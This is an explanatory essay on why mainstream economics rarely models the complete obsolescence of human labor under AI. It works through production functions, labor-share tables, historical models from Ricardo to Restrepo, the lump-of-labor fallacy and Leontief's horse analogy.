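# Why mainstream economics rarely models complete human labor obsolescence

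## What labor obsolescence means and the economics needed to discuss it

Labor obsolescence is the state of an economy whose output can grow without human work. In a stronger sense, it also means that people can no longer earn a living wage by working. It differs from full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task, because people may still do tasks that machines could do. Interest in both has grown with artificial intelligence (AI), especially with the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all the economically valuable work that people do.

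Economists have studied automation for two centuries, but few of their models let machines do all human work. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that AI would soon replace all human labor. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) noted that most studies had dealt with the immediate, moderate and likely effects of AI, such as marginal shifts in output or job losses in particular industries over the next few decades. Their survey also covers a smaller body of theory that explores more extreme effects.

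In September 2025, the US National Bureau of Economic Research held a conference on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that the organizers asked participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that such a technology exists. The organizers would not have needed to ask this if economists routinely made that assumption.

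Attention has since shifted. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list nine research challenges, including income distribution and decision-making power. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent preparation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reproduces three points from the statement, but the only specific risk in them is large-scale job displacement, which is not the same as labor obsolescence.

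### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Writers on automation often slide between four different claims:

- **People lose particular jobs.** Machines take over the work of telephone operators or tax preparers, who then look for other work.
- **The labor share falls.** The labor share is the fraction of national income paid for work, about 60% in the United States. When it falls, more of the income goes to the owners of machines, buildings and land.
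- **Human work stops mattering for growth.** Output would rise almost as fast if everybody stayed at home. This is labor obsolescence.
- **Human work cannot earn a living wage.** What an employer would pay for a person's time no longer covers food and housing. This is labor obsolescence in the strong sense.

Any of these can happen without the ones below it. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, runs a dashboard with the payroll company ADP that follows 4.6 million American workers. Lichtenberg reports that it shows employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labor market as a whole looks calm. This decline in particular jobs doesn't establish whether human work as a whole is losing value. Understanding how the other three outcomes differ requires some basic economics of pay.

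### What sets pay

Economists use a production function to describe how much output can be produced from given quantities of inputs. Its simplest form is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. Most such functions have constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output.

The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of labor. If a bakery with a fixed number of ovens makes 1,000 loaves a day with ten bakers and 1,060 with eleven, the marginal product of the eleventh baker is 60 loaves a day. A twelfth baker would add fewer because the ovens are getting crowded.

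In a competitive market, pay settles at the marginal product. The eleventh baker adds 60 loaves, so if the bakery paid that baker only 40 loaves' worth, a rival could offer 45 and still gain from the hire, and employers would keep bidding until pay reached 60. If the bakery paid 70, it would lose money on that baker and employ fewer. Since the bakers are interchangeable, all eleven earn 60. Pay depends on what one more worker adds, not on how important the work is as a whole. Bakers might earn little even in a town where bread is vital, because there are so many of them.

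The eleven bakers together earn 660 of the 1,060 loaves, which makes the bakery's labor share 62%. The other 400 go to whoever owns the ovens. Under constant returns to scale, if every input earns its marginal product, the payments add up exactly to output.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports a labor share for the whole United States of 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. That figure covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, so it is not directly comparable with the 2019 figure.

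These declines are recent, and growth theory developed around a more stable labor share. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified a roughly constant labor share as one of the regularities of industrial growth. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a later version of their survey, describes it as having been a cornerstone of the theory ever since. An economist who chooses a model because it keeps the labor share constant thereby excludes an economy in which the share falls to zero.

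Whether machines push pay up or down depends on whether they complement workers or substitute for them. An input is a complement to labor if more of it raises the value of work. Extra ovens are a complement because they give an additional baker somewhere to bake. An input is a substitute if it does the same work as labor, like a machine that kneads, shapes and bakes unattended. Many inputs are partly both. For example, a kneading machine replaces a baker's kneading but makes the baker's skill at decorating cakes worth more, since there are now more cakes to decorate.

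Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is below 1 when replacement is hard and above 1 when it is easy. Because capital accumulates much faster than the population grows, σ affects how income is divided between capital and labor. When σ is below 1, the scarce input takes a growing share of income. Trammell and Korinek give the example of food, which other goods replace poorly. People spent a larger share of their income on food when it was much scarcer. Labor is in a similar position as long as machines cannot operate without it. When σ rises above 1, the abundant input, capital, takes the growing share instead.

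General equilibrium analysis considers how all markets adjust together. If robots enter baking, an analysis of that market alone would predict lower pay for bakers. But bread also becomes cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, some bakers change trades, and investors build equipment for them to use. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their original level once investors have supplied enough capital for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain, though those in the occupations that suit the newcomers best may lose.

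However, the adjustment does not always prevent wages from falling. In another of their examples, robots become so productive that investors move capital from the equipment that human workers use to robot-only production. The economy-wide average wage can then fall, even though total output is higher.

### A falling labor share with rising wages

The labor share is a poor guide to wages, as a small numerical example shows. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and a stock of machines that can do everything the workers do. Total output is then the machines' output plus the workers' output, a form that Trammell and Korinek use as the simplest case of full automation. At the start, each worker makes 60 units a year and the machines together make 4,000. Every decade, investors build enough machines to raise machine output tenfold (about 26% a year), while better methods raise each worker's output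 by 10%. Each worker's pay equals the output that worker adds.

| Years from start | Wage per worker | Total wages | Machine output | Total output | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| 10 | 66.0 | 6,600 | 40,000 | 46,600 | 14% |
| 20 | 72.6 | 7,260 | 400,000 | 407,260 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 79.9 | 7,986 | 4,000,000 | 4,007,986 | 0.2% |

After thirty years the labor share has almost vanished, but every worker earns a third more than at the start. This happens because the wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per worker, and here output per worker grew about 400-fold while the share shrank about 300-fold.

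The same table shows that human work stops mattering for growth. If all 100 workers had stayed home in the first year, the economy would have lost 60% of its output. Thirty years later it would lose 0.2%, even though their wages are higher than ever.

If the only change is that capital moves away from the workers' equipment, each worker's output falls by 10% a decade instead of rising. The wage falls from 60 to 54, then 48.6, then 43.7, and the labor share after thirty years is 0.1%. The two economies would look almost identical in the national accounts. But if a person needs 50 units a year to live on, work in the second economy stops paying a living wage within twenty years.

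So far, real economies have resembled a much milder form of the happier version. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labor share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that lowered the share raised output by more than enough to offset the decline. They also estimate that a further decline would raise average wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied.

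Extending that finding to full automation would be rash. Autor and Kausik's data come from economies in which labor still took more than half of income. In their mathematics, if capital per worker is held fixed, a labor share of zero means a wage of zero, so at some point further falls in the share must lower wages. Wages in the table avoid this only because the stock of machines keeps growing and workers keep getting better at their work. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. Where the share falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

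*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which an expansion of AI lowers the labor share when σ exceeds 1, but lowers the wage only when σ exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers receive a smaller share of output, but output grows enough that their wages still rise.

Models of full automation can separate the outcomes just as sharply. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI makes it possible to do all work with compute, the computing capacity used to run AI systems, and that compute grows without limit. The labor share then tends to zero and human work no longer drives growth. People still earn wages because each hour they work saves compute that has other uses, and the average wage is at least as high as before AGI. This wage result assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and it may not hold if production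 also needs scarce land or energy. Restrepo writes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete", meaning that skills keep a price. Labor in his model still becomes obsolete in the weaker sense.

Average pay can mislead too, because it leaves out people who have no job. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat each job as a bundle of tasks that remains a human job as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person. As machines take over more tasks, total labor income and the number of human jobs can shrink together, so that pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or even rises. Many other models assume that everyone works at whatever wage the market offers, so they show no unemployment. Trammell and Korinek point out that a steep fall in wages in such a model may represent widespread unemployment, since many people will not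 work for very little.

### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation for why so few economists model full automation is that they have good reasons to set it aside. Simon's forecast failed, as others like it had, and after two centuries of mechanization most adults still work, at far higher pay. Economists can also point to theoretical reasons to expect that some human work will stay valuable however good machines become, which would make partial automation the case worth modelling.

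The other explanation is habit. Kulveit (2026), in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, argues that economists keep using assumptions that fit a human economy, such as that all consumers are people and that states enforce property rights. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, blames trained intuitions about "labor" and "capital" that fail for machines able to act as workers. On this view, the same habit keeps economists from asking who would hold power once the economy and the state no longer depended on people's work, and whether most people would lose their influence over both (disempowerment).

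## How often economists have modelled full automation

The premise of both explanations, that economists rarely model full automation, is only partly true. Economists have considered the idea for as long as they have studied machinery, and a small group of growth theorists has worked on it since about 2000. One useful test of whether a model counts is whether its output could keep growing if nobody worked. Some of the best-known papers on machines and workers fail this test because their machines still need operators, while a few papers on other subjects happen to pass it.

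### Ricardo, Samuelson and Zeira

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the early nineteenth century, long believed that machinery helped everyone, including workers, because it made goods cheaper. He retracted this view in 1821 in a chapter called "On Machinery", which he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist who produces food and other necessities owns £7,000 of buildings and tools and a fund of £13,000 for wages. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which refills the fund and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the workers to building a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of goods. The capitalist consumes the usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. From then on the business needs to produce only £7,500 a year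 to refill the smaller fund and yield the same profit. The capitalist is no worse off, but output has halved and the wage fund has shrunk by more than half.

The argument relies on a theory common at the time, that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods saved in advance. It also leaves some workers in place to run the machine, so it does not model full automation. Ricardo did consider full automation in a letter of June 1821 to the economist John Ramsay McCulloch. He wrote that if machines could do all the work that people did, nobody would demand labor, and only those who could buy or hire a machine would be able to consume anything. This is labor obsolescence in the strong sense, but Ricardo wrote only two sentences about it and did not model it.

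Many later economists thought Ricardo's chapter on machinery was a mistake. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that displaced workers would accept lower wages, other employers would take them on, and total output would not fall. Paul Samuelson defended Ricardo in his 1988 paper "Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery". Ricardo had assumed that in the long run wages sit at subsistence, the level at which the population just replaces itself. If wages fall below that level, the population shrinks until they recover, and the smaller workforce produces less. Samuelson proved that a profitable invention can reduce both output and the number of workers. His proof does not cover an economy that needs no workers, and its population mechanism does not describe a modern rich country.

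Joseph Zeira's "Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth" (1998) came closer, although its subject was the gap between rich and poor countries. It is an early task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or by machines. A machine saves labor but requires capital, so firms adopt it only where wages are high enough to justify the expense. Poor countries therefore go without machines that rich countries use, which widens the difference in productivity.

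In the simplest version of this model, machines do a fraction α of the tasks and people do the rest. Output is then Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where A is the general level of technology, and the labor share is 1 − α. If machines do 40% of the tasks, labor receives 60% of income. Setting α to 1 gives Y = A·K, which no longer includes labor. A standard model has therefore been able to represent full automation since 1998, although Zeira did not need that case to answer his question.

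### Models in which machines can do all the work

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modelled the automation of human work in his 2001 working paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". He took an ordinary growth model and added computers that could do people's jobs at a falling cost. At first the computers are expensive and do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Later they compete with people for most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. Meanwhile, economic growth speeds up by a factor of ten or more.

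Trammell and Korinek give a compact model that draws on Hanson and on a 2023 paper by Sasaki. Investors can use capital in two ways. They can turn it into equipment that workers use, or into robots that do the same work as people. Output is

Y = A·(zK)^α · (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α)

Here z is the fraction of capital used as equipment, θ is the number of workers that one unit of robot capital replaces, and α is now the share of income that goes to equipment. Investors start building robots once equipment per worker exceeds α / ((1 − α)θ).

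Suppose that α is one third and that a robot able to replace one worker costs 100 units of capital, so that θ is 0.01. The threshold is then 50 units of equipment per worker. Labor receives two thirds of income and equipment one third, so a worker earns twice as much as the equipment they use. With 50 units of equipment per worker, the wage equals the earnings of 100 units. A robot that costs 100 units and earns a worker's wage is then exactly as good an investment as more equipment, and it becomes a better one as equipment per worker rises above 50 units.

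Robots in this example never become cheaper or more capable. The economy accumulates equipment, wages rise, and eventually even an expensive robot is worth building. After that, robots and people are interchangeable, output grows at an accelerating rate as technology improves, and the labor share falls toward zero. Whether wages fall too depends on the direction of progress. With α at one third, they fall if robots improve more than three times as fast as technology in general. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labor share will probably arrive eventually, if it is possible, at whatever cost, to build machines that can do all work. Their argument depends heavily on that condition and on the assumption that equipment per worker keeps growing until robots are worth building.

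Two other papers, which economists often cite as models of robots replacing people, are less extreme. In "Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery" (2012), Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff assumed that machines replace young, unskilled workers and complement older, skilled ones, who also own the machines. Better machines lower the pay of the young, who then save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation starts with less capital and less skill, and the cycle repeats, so technical progress makes every later generation poorer. Sachs and Kotlikoff found that a government could prevent this by taxing the older people who gain and supporting the young. Skilled people remain essential throughout, so this is a model of partial automation.

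Andrew Berg, Edward Buffie and Luis-Felipe Zanna published "Should We Fear the Robot Revolution? (The Correct Answer Is Yes)" in 2018. They treated robots as a separate kind of capital that can replace human labor far more easily than buildings or ordinary machines can, and assumed that only capital owners and skilled workers save. In their main version, robots compete with people across the whole economy. Other versions limit robots to certain tasks, certain workers or one sector. Output and inequality rose in every version. The main version comes close to full automation, but robots are still not perfect substitutes for people, so wages fell at first and eventually recovered, though this could take generations.

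These papers disagree partly about saving. If the people who gain from automation spend their income instead of investing it, as retired owners of capital might, the stock of machines grows more slowly. Trammell and Korinek find that growth still accelerates if machines are perfect substitutes for labor and keep improving, because the return on saving becomes high enough to keep people investing, at least under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption.

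Land and other natural resources are a more serious limit. Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson in assuming that land receives a constant share of income, which they put at 5%. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by the income share of inputs that investment cannot increase. Before full automation, those inputs are labor and land, which together receive about two thirds of income, and afterwards only land remains. Dividing by 0.05 instead of 0.67 makes growth about 13 times as fast, so an economy that had grown by 2% a year would grow by about 27%. This result assumes that machines can make up for scarce land. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 2019 that if they cannot, land eventually halts growth and landowners take nearly all the income.

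Very rapid growth can also occur with a stable labor share. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray (2022) emphasized that growth can take off if machines can build more machines without human help, even if producing consumer goods still requires people. Labor can then keep a constant share of income, but only if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is exactly 1 in the production of consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends so heavily on one value.

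These models required no new mathematics. They use production functions, saving rates and capital accumulation, which graduate students meet in their first year, so a shortage of tools cannot explain why so few economists took up the subject. Trammell and Korinek note, however, that Anders Sandberg's 2013 overview of models of a technological singularity appeared before mainstream economists had started to analyze the transformative potential of AI. Most of the models in that overview did not specify how AI would fit into a standard economic model.

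### The turn of 2025

Economists' interest in AI grew quickly after 2017, when the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held its first conference on the subject. Agrawal and colleagues describe the resulting 2019 volume as focusing mainly on narrow systems that excelled at specific tasks. But one chapter, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines growth as machines take over more and more tasks. The last chapter records remarks by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who told the conference that there was little people could do that computers would not eventually do too.

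Economists began to organize work on the more extreme case in 2024. Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled a transition to an economy in which machines can do every task. That March, a workshop on the economics of transformative AI met at Asilomar in California, and a longer document on research priorities, the *ETAI White Paper* (2024), came out in November. The NBER conference at Stanford followed in September 2025.

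Brynjolfsson opened it by telling the participants that economists had to "radically increase our attention to AI". Each author had to work out what transformative AI would mean for their own specialty. One of Brynjolfsson's descriptions of this AI was "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Agrawal and colleagues explain this as millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every cognitive domain and work 10 to 100 times as fast.

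The assignment was bold for economists, but it did not amount to full automation, because a genius in a data center cannot lay bricks or wash a patient. The volume's sixteen papers also interpret the assignment very differently. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model AI that may displace routine knowledge workers entirely while the most gifted people move on to more novel problems. Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back research even if intelligence were unlimited. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre identify 7.2 million workers in present-day American occupations who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. People still have plenty to do in all three papers. Restrepo's chapter goes much further, with the labor share tending to zero.

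Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their research agenda the same year, describing an "urgent need" to understand how transformative AI could reshape economic models, institutions and policies. Three prominent figures in the field thus considered the existing work inadequate.

### What the counts measure

*AI-engaged economics papers are growing rapidly*, an August 2025 Marginal Revolution blog post, reports that the share of economics papers that are about AI or use it rose tenfold in five years to 5%, the most quoted figure on economists' attention to AI. The post credits research by Eamon Duede and colleagues.

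Counts of economics papers that engage with AI can include papers that only use it as a tool. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, examined about 77 million papers from 20 fields and counted a paper as engaged with AI if its abstract contained at least one term from a list, such as "machine learning" or "deep neural network". By that method, a paper that uses a neural network to predict house prices counts as much as a theory of an economy without workers. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) improves on this by separating academic works that use AI methods from those that merely contain one of 60 AI-related terms, but it still doesn't isolate research on how AI affects the economy.

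AI use is now so common in economics that papers written with AI could outnumber papers about it in any count that includes both. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that between 25% and 50% of economics working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026. Far fewer authors mention using it. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used language models to check the acknowledgments in all 11,718 NBER working papers issued between 2018 and October 2026. The share acknowledging AI use rose from zero to about one in twenty. Most of these papers could be about any economic topic.

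Surveys of research on AI suggest that it focuses on other topics. *Artificial Intelligence in Economics Research* (Bahoo, Goodell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 2,231 articles published between 1990 and November 2024 and sorted them into five streams, including financial markets and prediction, none of which is about full automation. *Mapping the AI literature* (Poquiz and Hampton, 2025), a poster, reports that the largest share of published studies deals with AI in human resources, which covers matters such as hiring.

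Papers on full automation are also a small part of new work in the fast-growing economics of AI. RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a regular list of working papers, contained 22 papers on June 29. The first ones covered people's distrust of algorithms, algorithms that play the prisoner's dilemma, and bias in advertising tests. The March 2 issue had 26, beginning with a study of AI advice and another of AI-made music. Papers that do address full automation include *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).

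Nobody seems to have counted the models of full automation. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, lists a repository of such models among the public goods that the field lacks. Broad text analyses can't replace a count. One from the Philadelphia Fed covers 281,102 economics papers and articles from 1985 to 2025 and identifies "artificial intelligence" as a policy topic of the 2020s. But it includes only phrases that occur at least 250 times, so it could miss a literature of a few dozen papers. Even if 100 of the 281,102 modelled full automation, they would make up only 0.04% of the total.

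### The top five journals

Economists attach special importance to five journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. No count of full-automation models exists for these either. Gomes, in *Economics Research in the Twenty-First Century*, classified all 11,356 articles that these five and two other leading journals published from 2000 to 2024. Each article received three keywords from a list of one hundred, but the keywords are too broad to identify the articles in which machines do all the work. One keyword, for example, covers every aspect of population change.

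Top journals have published articles that explore the idea. Samuelson's defence of Ricardo appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*, and Zeira's task model in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The clearest case is "The Race between Man and Machine", which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in the *American Economic Review* in 2018. In their model, machines take over old tasks while inventors create new ones in which people have the advantage. If capital is cheap enough relative to labor, inventors stop creating tasks for people, and the economy ends in full automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo state this outcome formally but devote most of the article to the case in which new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones and the labor share stays constant.

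Full automation has typically entered the top journals as an extreme case in a model about something else. Papers that focus on it, such as Hanson's, have mostly appeared as working papers, book chapters, or articles in more specialized journals. These publication records don't show whether editors rejected such papers or economists wrote too few of them.

A count of academic papers would also miss work done outside universities. In June 2026, The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* reported that the center of the field was moving away from universities and that most academic economists seemed "oddly uninterested" in studying the impact of AI. Joel Becker of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, makes the same complaint in *Economists, mobilize*. Becker argues that the field is so shallow that economists who joined it could quickly make important contributions.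 Becker is trying to recruit them and offers no figures, but the thin publication record supports the point.

As of 2026, models built around full automation probably make up well under 1% of economics papers. This estimate is based on the 5% figure for all papers that use or study AI, and on how few of those concern full automation. Economists do have the tools to model it, and such models form a small but growing specialty with its own survey, conference volume and research agenda. In the leading journals, full automation remains a limiting case, and none of the best-known articles there makes it the main subject.

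## The lump-of-labor fallacy and what it rules out

Economists often respond to predictions that machines will take all the jobs by citing the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. Tito Boeri and co-authors wrote in 2017 that economists are "active militants" against this belief (quoted in the 2018 blog post *The Nastiest Motives of Nasty People*). The belief is mistaken, but a prediction of labor obsolescence doesn't have to rest on it.

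### From a dockyard to the textbooks

The phrase "lump of labor" comes from David Schloss, a British investigator of wages, who used it in an 1891 article on why workers disliked being paid by the piece. In *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, Schloss describes a dockyard worker who made washers with a boring machine. The worker made about twice as many on piece rates as on a daily wage and felt guilty, saying, "I am taking away the work of another man."

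Schloss thought that many workers believed there was only so much work, so everyone should go slowly to make it stretch to more people. They expected that the unemployed would then find jobs, employers would have to compete for labor, and wages would rise. Schloss replied that if slow work created jobs, so would bad tools, and a country could employ its unemployed by replacing steam ploughs with wooden ones, and eventually by having people scratch the soil with their fingers. He did not explain where new work comes from, saying that a full treatment would lead too far from the subject.

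In *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, Tom Walker, a longtime critic of the phrase, writes that opponents of a shorter working day later took it over, even though Schloss had called hours a separate question and favored an eight-hour day. Raymond Bye's *Principles of Economics*, a popular textbook first published in 1924, taught students to refute the fallacy, and Paul Samuelson's *Economics* did the same for later generations. Walker found no evidence in either book that anybody held the belief, and Bye and Samuelson gave different explanations of why it was wrong.

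Walker's main complaint is that economists attribute belief in a fixed amount of work to people who have other reasons for their views. In a 1996 paper on shorter hours in Germany, for example, Jennifer Hunt wrote that popular support for the policy usually rested on this belief, but she cited nobody who held it. Supporters could argue instead, as the British economist Sydney Chapman did in 1909, that rested workers produce more per hour. On Walker's reading, the higher output per hour lowers costs and can create jobs by raising demand. Walker repeated the charge in an academic journal in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor* (2007).

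Walker goes too far in a later blog post, *as common as ditchwater* (2016), which dismisses the theory as Schloss's own fiction, a caricature of working-class speech. Schloss had evidence from a labourers' union in Bradford, which warned its members that doing double work left others unemployed all year, and from a stevedore, who told a government commission that men on piece rates should share the day's work with those standing outside. Walker also found the belief stated explicitly by an educated writer. *‘A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed’* quotes the Scottish church leader and political economist Thomas Chalmers, who held that "there is a certain quantity of work to be done" and that cheaper labor would not extend it much.

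So some people have believed in a lump of labor. But someone can predict labor obsolescence and still think that the amount of work is unlimited, if they expect machines to do it. Calling that prediction a lump-of-labor fallacy repeats the mistake that Walker describes.

### One example, worked twice

The argument against a fixed amount of work is that lower costs lead to new jobs. Suppose a town spends $5,000 a day on shirts. Fifty workers, each paid $100 a day, sew 500 shirts, and there are no other costs, so a shirt sells for $10. Then a firm builds a machine that lets ten workers sew the same 500 shirts, and rents it out for $1,000 a day. Wages and rent now come to $2,000 a day, or $4 a shirt, and forty workers lose their jobs.

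If shirtmakers compete, the price falls from $10 to $4 and their customers save $3,000 a day. If they don't, the price stays at $10 and the owners make an extra $3,000 a day in profit. Either way, somebody has $3,000 to spend on something else, such as restaurant meals.

In the first version of the example, only people can cook. The restaurants use the $3,000 to hire thirty cooks at $100 a day, and the $1,000 in rent pays ten people to build and repair sewing machines. With the ten people still sewing, the town has fifty jobs, as before, and it now has restaurant meals as well as shirts. Employment recovers because the $4,000 that the forty workers used to earn now pays the cooks and mechanics.

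The recovery takes time, and it may not reach the people who lost their jobs. A fifty-five-year-old who sews for a living, for example, may never become a cook. In a 1917 passage reproduced in *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017), the American labor economist Robert Hoxie accepted the economists' argument for society as a whole in the long run, but not for a particular group of workers.

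In the second version, robots can cook as well as people. Suppose it costs $30 to have a robot do one person's daily work, including power, repairs and a return for its owner. The restaurants again take in $3,000 a day, but this now pays for 100 days' worth of cooking instead of 30. There is more work than in the first version, but no restaurant will pay a person more than $30 a day, because a robot does the same work for that. If robots can also sew and repair machines at this cost, the other workers face the same limit.

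Further rounds of spending don't help workers. The robots' owners may spend their income on haircuts and gardens, but if robots can cut hair and plant flowers for $30 a day, the new jobs pay people at most $30 a day too.

The outcome depends on c. If c were $150, restaurants would hire people at $100 and the second version would end like the first. If c were $3, the same $3,000 would buy 1,000 days of cooking, and people could earn at most $3 a day. Cheaper meals would let workers buy more with these low wages, but they would also have to pay for things that robots may not make cheap, such as land to live on.

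The argument therefore shows that there will be more work if people spend what they save, but not that humans will do that work at a living wage. The same limit applies in Restrepo's model of AGI, with compute in place of robots.

In *A World Without Work*, the British economist Daniel Susskind (2026) agrees that people who feared machines in the past were repeatedly wrong, because they saw machines displacing workers but overlooked the higher demand for people in tasks that machines could not do. But as machines take over more tasks, that demand can weaken until it no longer makes up for the displacement. Susskind calls the failure to see this the "lump of labor fallacy fallacy". In *What will remain for people to do*, he argues that some tasks would probably be left to people even under AGI, but that this leaves open whether the pay would be enough to live on.

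Many economists still reason from the first version. In *On the Money*, Baker (2026) responds to the fears of Bill Gates and Elon Musk by pointing out that American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973 without causing mass unemployment. This is good evidence about machines that left plenty for people to do. Baker adds that the working week can change, since 300 million 20-hour jobs provide as many hours as 150 million 40-hour jobs. Shorter hours can spread work among more people, but they don't raise what an hour of work is worth to an employer, so two people who share a $30 job earn $15 each.

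### Leontief's horses

An economy can grow enormously while one kind of worker becomes obsolete. Wassily Leontief illustrated this with horses. In *Is technological unemployment inevitable*, Leontief (1979) also used horses to show how misleading output per worker, the usual measure of labor productivity, can be. If tractors gradually replace horses while the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse keeps rising until the last horse is gone. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers need the workers.

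For a long time, horses seemed to support the argument that the amount of work is not fixed. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on an English canal as on a road, so some observers expected transport to need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to ship much more, and total demand for horses held steady or grew. Railways competed with horses more directly. Of the 29 daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, one was left by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* collects these figures and compares the railway to a machine that takes over one task and makes the remaining ones more valuable.

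The internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly all the work horses did. This was hard to see at first, because early tractors were poor substitutes for horses. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. But by 1950 the US horse population was 70% below its peak, and by 1960, 85% below. Hay prices halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to keep, but not cheap enough to keep them in work. Most of the work horses still do, such as racing and pony rides, requires a horse.

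Most economists reject Leontief's comparison of workers to horses, partly because his warnings about workers have not come true so far. They can also reply that people, unlike horses, own property, vote and consume.

Unlike horses, people can own property, so those who own shares in a robot company gain when robots replace workers. But that income comes from dividends rather than wages, and people who own little would receive little of it.

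Leontief took up the second difference himself in 1983, when he joked that the outcome would have been very different if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party. Voters can demand pensions, shorter hours or a share of the machines' earnings, as long as their votes still count. Leontief thought that governments would have to provide such income because the market, left alone, would deal with surplus workers as it had dealt with horses.

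The third difference between people and horses is that an economy serves human wants, whereas it served horses only as far as their owners chose to feed them. This matters less than it seems, because a want becomes demand only when someone can pay, and consumers who live on wages lose that money when they lose their jobs. Consumption protects human work only where customers insist on a human worker, as racegoers insist on a horse.

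So the reply gives good reasons to think people could avoid the fate of horses. But only one of them, a preference for human workers, suggests that employers would keep paying for human labor. The others are reasons people might have an income without working.

### Unlimited work for machines

Steven Byrnes, the AI researcher who blames economists' training for their neglect of AGI, uses the fallacy to argue against them. His 2025 essay *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* starts from economists' standard view that when a country's population grows, wages may dip at first, but the new workers find productive things to do and labor keeps its value. He argues that an AI system that could found companies, do research and learn new jobs would also find productive things to do, because unexploited opportunities would be as open to AI workers as to people.

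On its own, this principle favors high human wages. If there is always valuable work for one more AI worker, the chips, electricity and robots that make up such a worker should stay expensive, and c should stay high. But economists also know that manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them and learn how to make them better, which implies that c should fall. Byrnes concludes that the price depends on whether new uses for AI workers outpace new factories to produce them, and that this process would make the economy grow by much more than 100% a year.

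Byrnes expects factories to make enough AI hardware to push the price of AI labor down toward its cost. His rough guess, based on how much calculation a human brain does, is that the computing and electricity for an AI with superhuman abilities would cost well under ten cents an hour, not counting a robot body. At that cost, pay for desk work would be capped below 80 cents for an eight-hour day. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar result by treating AGI as a huge increase in the supply of labor, which lowers wages unless capital or technology keeps up.

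One reader of Byrnes's essay points out that a healthy job market might then mean little for people. If there were 100 AI workers for every human one, unemployment among all workers, human and artificial, could be about 1% even if no human had a job.

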